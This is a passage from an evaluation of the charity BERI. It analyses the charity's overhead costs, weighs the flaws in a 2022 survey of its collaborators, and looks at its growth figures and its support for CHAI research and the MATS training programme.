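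These figures make BERI look a little cheaper than it is. In 2024, BERI passed $1,521,400 to MATS Research, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and a single large transfer takes little work. Without it, management's share rises to 6.8%. More importantly, a tax return counts staff time spent on a charity's purpose as programme spending. In 2023, BERI counted only 12% of its officers' and key employees' pay as management. Much of the work that its 2017 budget called core, such as onboarding and paying contractors, may now count as programme spending. A university would usually treat similar work by its central offices as an indirect cost.

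BERI may also avoid some costs because universities pay them. When an engineer on BERI's payroll works in a Berkeley laboratory, the university provides the desk, heating and often the internet connection, but it receives no overhead on the engineer's wages.

BERI's help is free to its main university partners, but its tax return shows $279,826 earned from services in 2023, about 4% of its income, so some other clients probably paid. General support from donors also helps cover BERI's core costs, and a price comparison that counted only the money earmarked for CHAI would leave out that support.

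By 2024, BERI's overhead was probably close to what Open Philanthropy would pay a university. One of BERI's machine learning engineers earned about $182,000 in 2023, including benefits. A university charging 10% overhead would add about $18,200. At BERI's 2024 ratio of management to programme spending, BERI would add about $10,500, and perhaps considerably more if it counted its core work the way the 2017 budget did. The $7,700 difference equals a little over two weeks of the engineer's pay, so if the engineer's work is worth at least what it costs, a hiring delay of a few weeks would matter more than the difference in overhead.

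## What collaborators and BERI report about results

In January 2022, BERI sent an anonymous survey to 58 people it had worked with, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied. According to BERI (2022), they thought on average that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of the researchers' time or effort. That leaves 11% that would have gone ahead much the same. Asked separately, respondents said BERI had made 1% of projects slower or more difficult.

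These figures are the most direct public evidence of what BERI's help changed. The survey is too imprecise for a donor to conclude that BERI makes one project possible for every three it helps.

### How BERI calculated the percentages

BERI asked each person for percentages of their own projects and averaged the answers, which can give a very different figure from the share of all projects. Suppose one researcher had ten projects and would have lost one without BERI, while another had a single project and would have lost it. Their answers, 10% and 100%, average 55%, but BERI saved two of the eleven projects, or 18%. The true share could also be higher than the average, if the people with the most projects depended on BERI most. BERI acknowledged in a footnote that its results assumed every collaborator had the same number of projects, and that this assumption was false.

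BERI's summary also makes the answers look more certain than they were, because it leaves out the word "probably". The question was which projects would "probably" not have happened without BERI. A researcher who thought each of her ten projects had a 60% chance of not happening without BERI could truthfully answer 100%, although she would expect to lose only six. If she put the chance at 40%, she could truthfully answer 0%, although she would expect to lose four.

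The 1% figure is the rounded average (0.9%) of only 23 answers to the question about harm. Of those respondents, 22 said BERI had made none of their projects harder, and one said it had made 20% of them harder. Even if the five people who skipped the question had all said 20%, the average would be only about 4%.

To estimate the value of BERI's help, a donor also has to decide how much a delay reduces a project's value. If all the projects were equally valuable and a delay or extra effort would have reduced a project's value by a tenth, BERI would be responsible for about 40% of their total value. About 5 percentage points would come from the 54% of projects that would have faced delay or extra effort, and 35 from the 35% that would not have happened. Whether a project would have happened without BERI is the hardest thing for respondents to judge, and nearly all of the estimate depends on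 it. The projects that would not have happened were probably also less valuable than average, because researchers push hardest for the work they care about most.

### Who received the survey and who replied

The 30 people who did not reply could have changed the results a lot. If they had all said that none of their projects depended on BERI, the average would have been about 17% (28 × 35 ÷ 58) instead of 35%. If they had all said 100%, it would have been about 69%. Neither extreme is likely. People whom BERI had hardly helped had less reason to reply, but some who relied on it heavily may just have been busy. If the 30 had given answers half as high on average as those who replied, the overall average would have been 26%.

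This range allows only for missing replies, not for how BERI chose the recipients. BERI favoured people it had helped recently, including 47 in 2021, which makes sense because they remember more. It also added some earlier clients who had worked with it particularly closely. Including them probably raised the figures, since they had presumably gained more from BERI than most.

Respondents also had reasons to rate BERI generously. Its help is free, and good survey results make it easier for BERI to raise the money to continue. Anonymity protects critics from embarrassment but does not remove this incentive. Even an honest researcher may not know what would have happened without BERI's help. For example, a researcher who took a purchase straight to BERI never found out how long the university would have taken.

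The 35% probably overstates BERI's advantage for a donor choosing between BERI and a direct grant to the university. BERI asked only what would have happened without BERI, but the donor needs to know what would have happened if the university had received the same money. BERI often provides money as well as administration, so some projects may have depended on its budget rather than its speed.

### Praise and complaints

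In their written comments, respondents mostly praised BERI for being quick and easy to deal with. One said it helped with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Another liked its willingness to support experiments. A third, who had set up an organisation with BERI's help, was not sure whether they could have done so without it, which shows how hard the survey's main question was to answer.

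Five of the ten published comments about what people liked mentioned their contact at BERI. Bernath was BERI's only full-time core employee at the time, so most of this praise was presumably for him. The praise is good evidence that he did the job well, but weaker evidence about the service BERI would provide after it grew and other people took over.

BERI published four answers about what people disliked, but only two were complaints. One respondent found about 90% of BERI's advice good and thought they would sometimes have done better to follow their own intuition. The other complaint came from the researcher who lost BERI's support after leaving an organisation. Because BERI ties its help to a group, a researcher who moves can lose it just when a new job brings more administration. BERI removed identifying details, including the example of bad advice, and left out one comment that it could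 not anonymise.

Six months later, sawyer summed up the survey for job applicants as "people like BERI". BERI surveyed its collaborators again in 2024, when it worked with more than twice as many groups, and elizabethcooper recommended the results to applicants that October. She also wrote that BERI had "numerous examples" of projects that would not have happened without its support, but she did not name any. Her claim agrees with the 2022 survey, but she is BERI's deputy director and was writing a recruitment post.

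### Early cases and the records BERI planned to keep

The two testimonials in the 2017 proposal describe specific tasks, which makes it easier to see what BERI changed. Kone, the Berkeley administrator, said that when CHAI held its workshop outside normal hours, BERI's event coordinator could be there "when nobody else could be". Her statement is some evidence that BERI helped, because she worked for the university whose staff were unavailable. But she did not say that CHAI would have cancelled the workshop without the coordinator, and the researchers might have set up the rooms themselves.

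Milli compared BERI's web developer with herself, not with a contractor hired by the university. He handled requests much faster than she had, and she could focus more on learning about AI safety. CHAI would still have had a website without him, so both cases seem to belong with the 54% of projects that would have happened anyway, but with more delay or effort. Saving a doctoral student's time is useful, but how useful depends on how many hours she saves and what she does with them.

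BERI hoped to estimate such hours in the private records it planned in 2017, and was willing to add other measures if they did not take too many resources, especially researchers' time. The 2022 survey gave outsiders some idea of researchers' satisfaction, but its question about slower projects did not cover the length of the delay, so a respondent could have meant two days or two years.

BERI's planned records of refused requests could provide a better test of the 35% figure than another survey of people it had helped. BERI could ask the researchers it turned down whether they did the work anyway. If most of them did it through their universities, the 35% would look too high. The comparison would be imperfect because in 2017 BERI checked whether somebody else could do each task, so it may have refused the ones that were easiest to do elsewhere.

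Once BERI began to vet groups instead of individual tasks, it probably had fewer refused requests to follow up on. But it could also compare the groups it accepted in its application rounds with similar groups it narrowly rejected. A year later, it could ask both what they had managed to hire, buy and finish.

### Annual reports and predictions

BERI's transparency page links to annual reports for 2020 through 2023, which BERI says contain "qualitative summaries" of its activities. BERI ended the 2020 and 2021 reports with predictions about its activities in the following year. For 2024, BERI (2024) published goals as well as predictions, to support its commitment to transparency and accountability.

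Predictions help outsiders because an organisation that makes them cannot choose its measure of success after it knows the outcome. Goals are a little different because BERI could miss an ambitious one and still have had a good year. Predictions about BERI's own activities, though, mainly test its planning. Correctly predicting ten new collaborations would show that BERI understood its capacity, but not that the ten groups did better research.

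BERI then published much less about itself. In July 2025 its transparency page still listed the 2023 annual report as the latest, and in April 2026 BERI announced *Coming Up for Air* as its first blog post in nearly two years. The gap matters because, as Timelines Wiki noted, BERI has little outside coverage, so most information about it comes from its own blog and reports. The gap is also understandable for such a small team. According to elizabethcooper, even a short BERI blog post often went through three or four rounds of editing, and its writers were also the people researchers asked for help.

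### Groups, people and money

BERI has reported steady growth in the number of groups it helps, although it has not always counted the same thing.

| Date | Number | What BERI counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 14 | University collaborations |
| July 2022 | 22 | Research groups |
| Early 2024 | 37 | University groups |
| April 2026 | More than 115 | Active collaborations, in 15 countries |
| 2026 home page | More than 150 | Groups and projects supported |

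The last two figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because BERI now also counts sponsored projects outside universities. Below the total of 150, BERI's home page also gives the number of groups and projects as over 115 in one place and over 105 in others, probably because BERI did not update all the text at once.

The growth is still evidence that researchers want BERI's help. Groups have to apply, and they probably would not if BERI had a reputation for wasting their time. But the help is free, so demand for it does not show that it is worth what donors pay.

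A count of groups also doesn't measure how much help each one received. Cooper spent 35% of her time on direct support in the year to October 2024. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that is 700 hours, or about 19 for each of the 37 groups BERI had at the start of 2024. The executive director helped groups too, and some groups surely needed far more help than others, but many probably got only a few days of the core staff's time in a year. That can be enough to hire an engineer who then works for the group full time, or it can go to paying some invoices.

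BERI's financial totals are even harder to compare. In *BERI seeking new collaborators*, sawyer (2020) put the administrative and operational support BERI had given university groups by May 2020 at over $1 million. In July 2023, BERI put it at over $6 million. On its 2026 home page, BERI reports more than $33 million for all "program spending since 2017". That category is much broader, so the fivefold difference in under three years doesn't measure growth in support for university groups.

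The $33 million probably includes BERI's now-closed grants programme, because BERI counts "grantees" among the more than 550 people it has supported. The early grants were large compared with its university work. Timelines Wiki lists grants totalling $1,375,000 between September 2017 and March 2018. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, received $1 million of this, including $800,000 towards buying a permanent venue. The venue may have been a good use of money, but funding it doesn't show whether BERI helps university researchers.

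The total also includes sponsored projects and money that BERI passes on to other organisations. In April 2026, BERI reported more than $8.26 million in grants for 2025 but did not make clear whether it had received or given out the money. Either way, the figure measures how much money BERI handled. If two groups hire the same engineer for the same work, the one that pays more adds more to BERI's total.

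### Research at CHAI

Papers are closer to what donors ultimately want. Russell (2023) wrote in *Progress Report* that student researchers at CHAI, BERI's oldest partner, published 32 papers between May 2022 and April 2023. Four students finished their doctorates, and CHAI added three postdocs and two graduate students. In the best-known project, CHAI researchers and their co-authors beat superhuman Go-playing AI systems with a strategy that Russell called silly and said no human would fall for.

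BERI may have contributed to this work through the computing cluster it had bought for CHAI, the engineers it hired for the centre, and the interns it supported with Open Philanthropy funding. But Russell arranged CHAI's publications by the researcher's position, such as affiliate, research fellow or graduate student, so the lists do not show who paid for the help behind each paper. A citation for the Go paper cannot show whether the authors used the cluster or could have found other computers.

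One of the publications closely resembles the engineering work that BERI proposed in 2017. CHAI researchers and others released *imitation*, a set of reusable programs for imitation learning, in which an AI system learns a task from examples of someone doing it. The progress report names the paper's ten authors but not their employers. Even if BERI paid one of them, it would deserve credit only for the difference that person made.

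Acknowledgements in papers would not settle this either, because BERI has been relaxed about credit and some of the work it helped with does not mention it. To trace its contribution, someone would have to match BERI's payroll and purchase records to particular papers and ask the researchers what they would have done without BERI. CHAI could do this fairly easily for a few projects. It would be harder to learn how much BERI's quick help with travel or paperwork added to the research.

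### The early MATS programme

BERI's part in MATS is easier to identify because MATS was a distinct programme with its own grants. It began as SERI MATS, a collaboration with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Open Philanthropy described it as a seminar and independent research programme that gave scholars talks, workshops and mentors in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It also introduced them to alignment researchers in Berkeley.

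Open Philanthropy first supported MATS through BERI in November 2021. In April 2022 it recommended $1,008,127 for the second cohort, a sum it updated in January 2023. By November 2023 it had recommended a further $2,641,368, and BERI was working on the programme with another charity, AI Safety Support. The two sums total about $3.65 million, nearly as much as the $3.9 million Open Philanthropy gave BERI for CHAI and its general university work.

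MATS grew while BERI was supporting it, and the larger grants suggest that its main funder approved. A short programme for scholars who are mostly not university employees also seems a good use of an outside charity. But the grant descriptions cover what MATS offered, not what its scholars went on to do. Most of the credit for their research would belong to the scholars, their mentors and the people who ran the programme.

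AI Safety Support was also sharing this work by 2023, so BERI was not the only organisation that could have done it. If BERI had not existed in 2021, the organisers might have found another charity after some delay. If the delay had meant one fewer cohort, BERI's help would have been worth about as much as that cohort's training, for which Open Philanthropy was willing to pay roughly $1 million in 2022.
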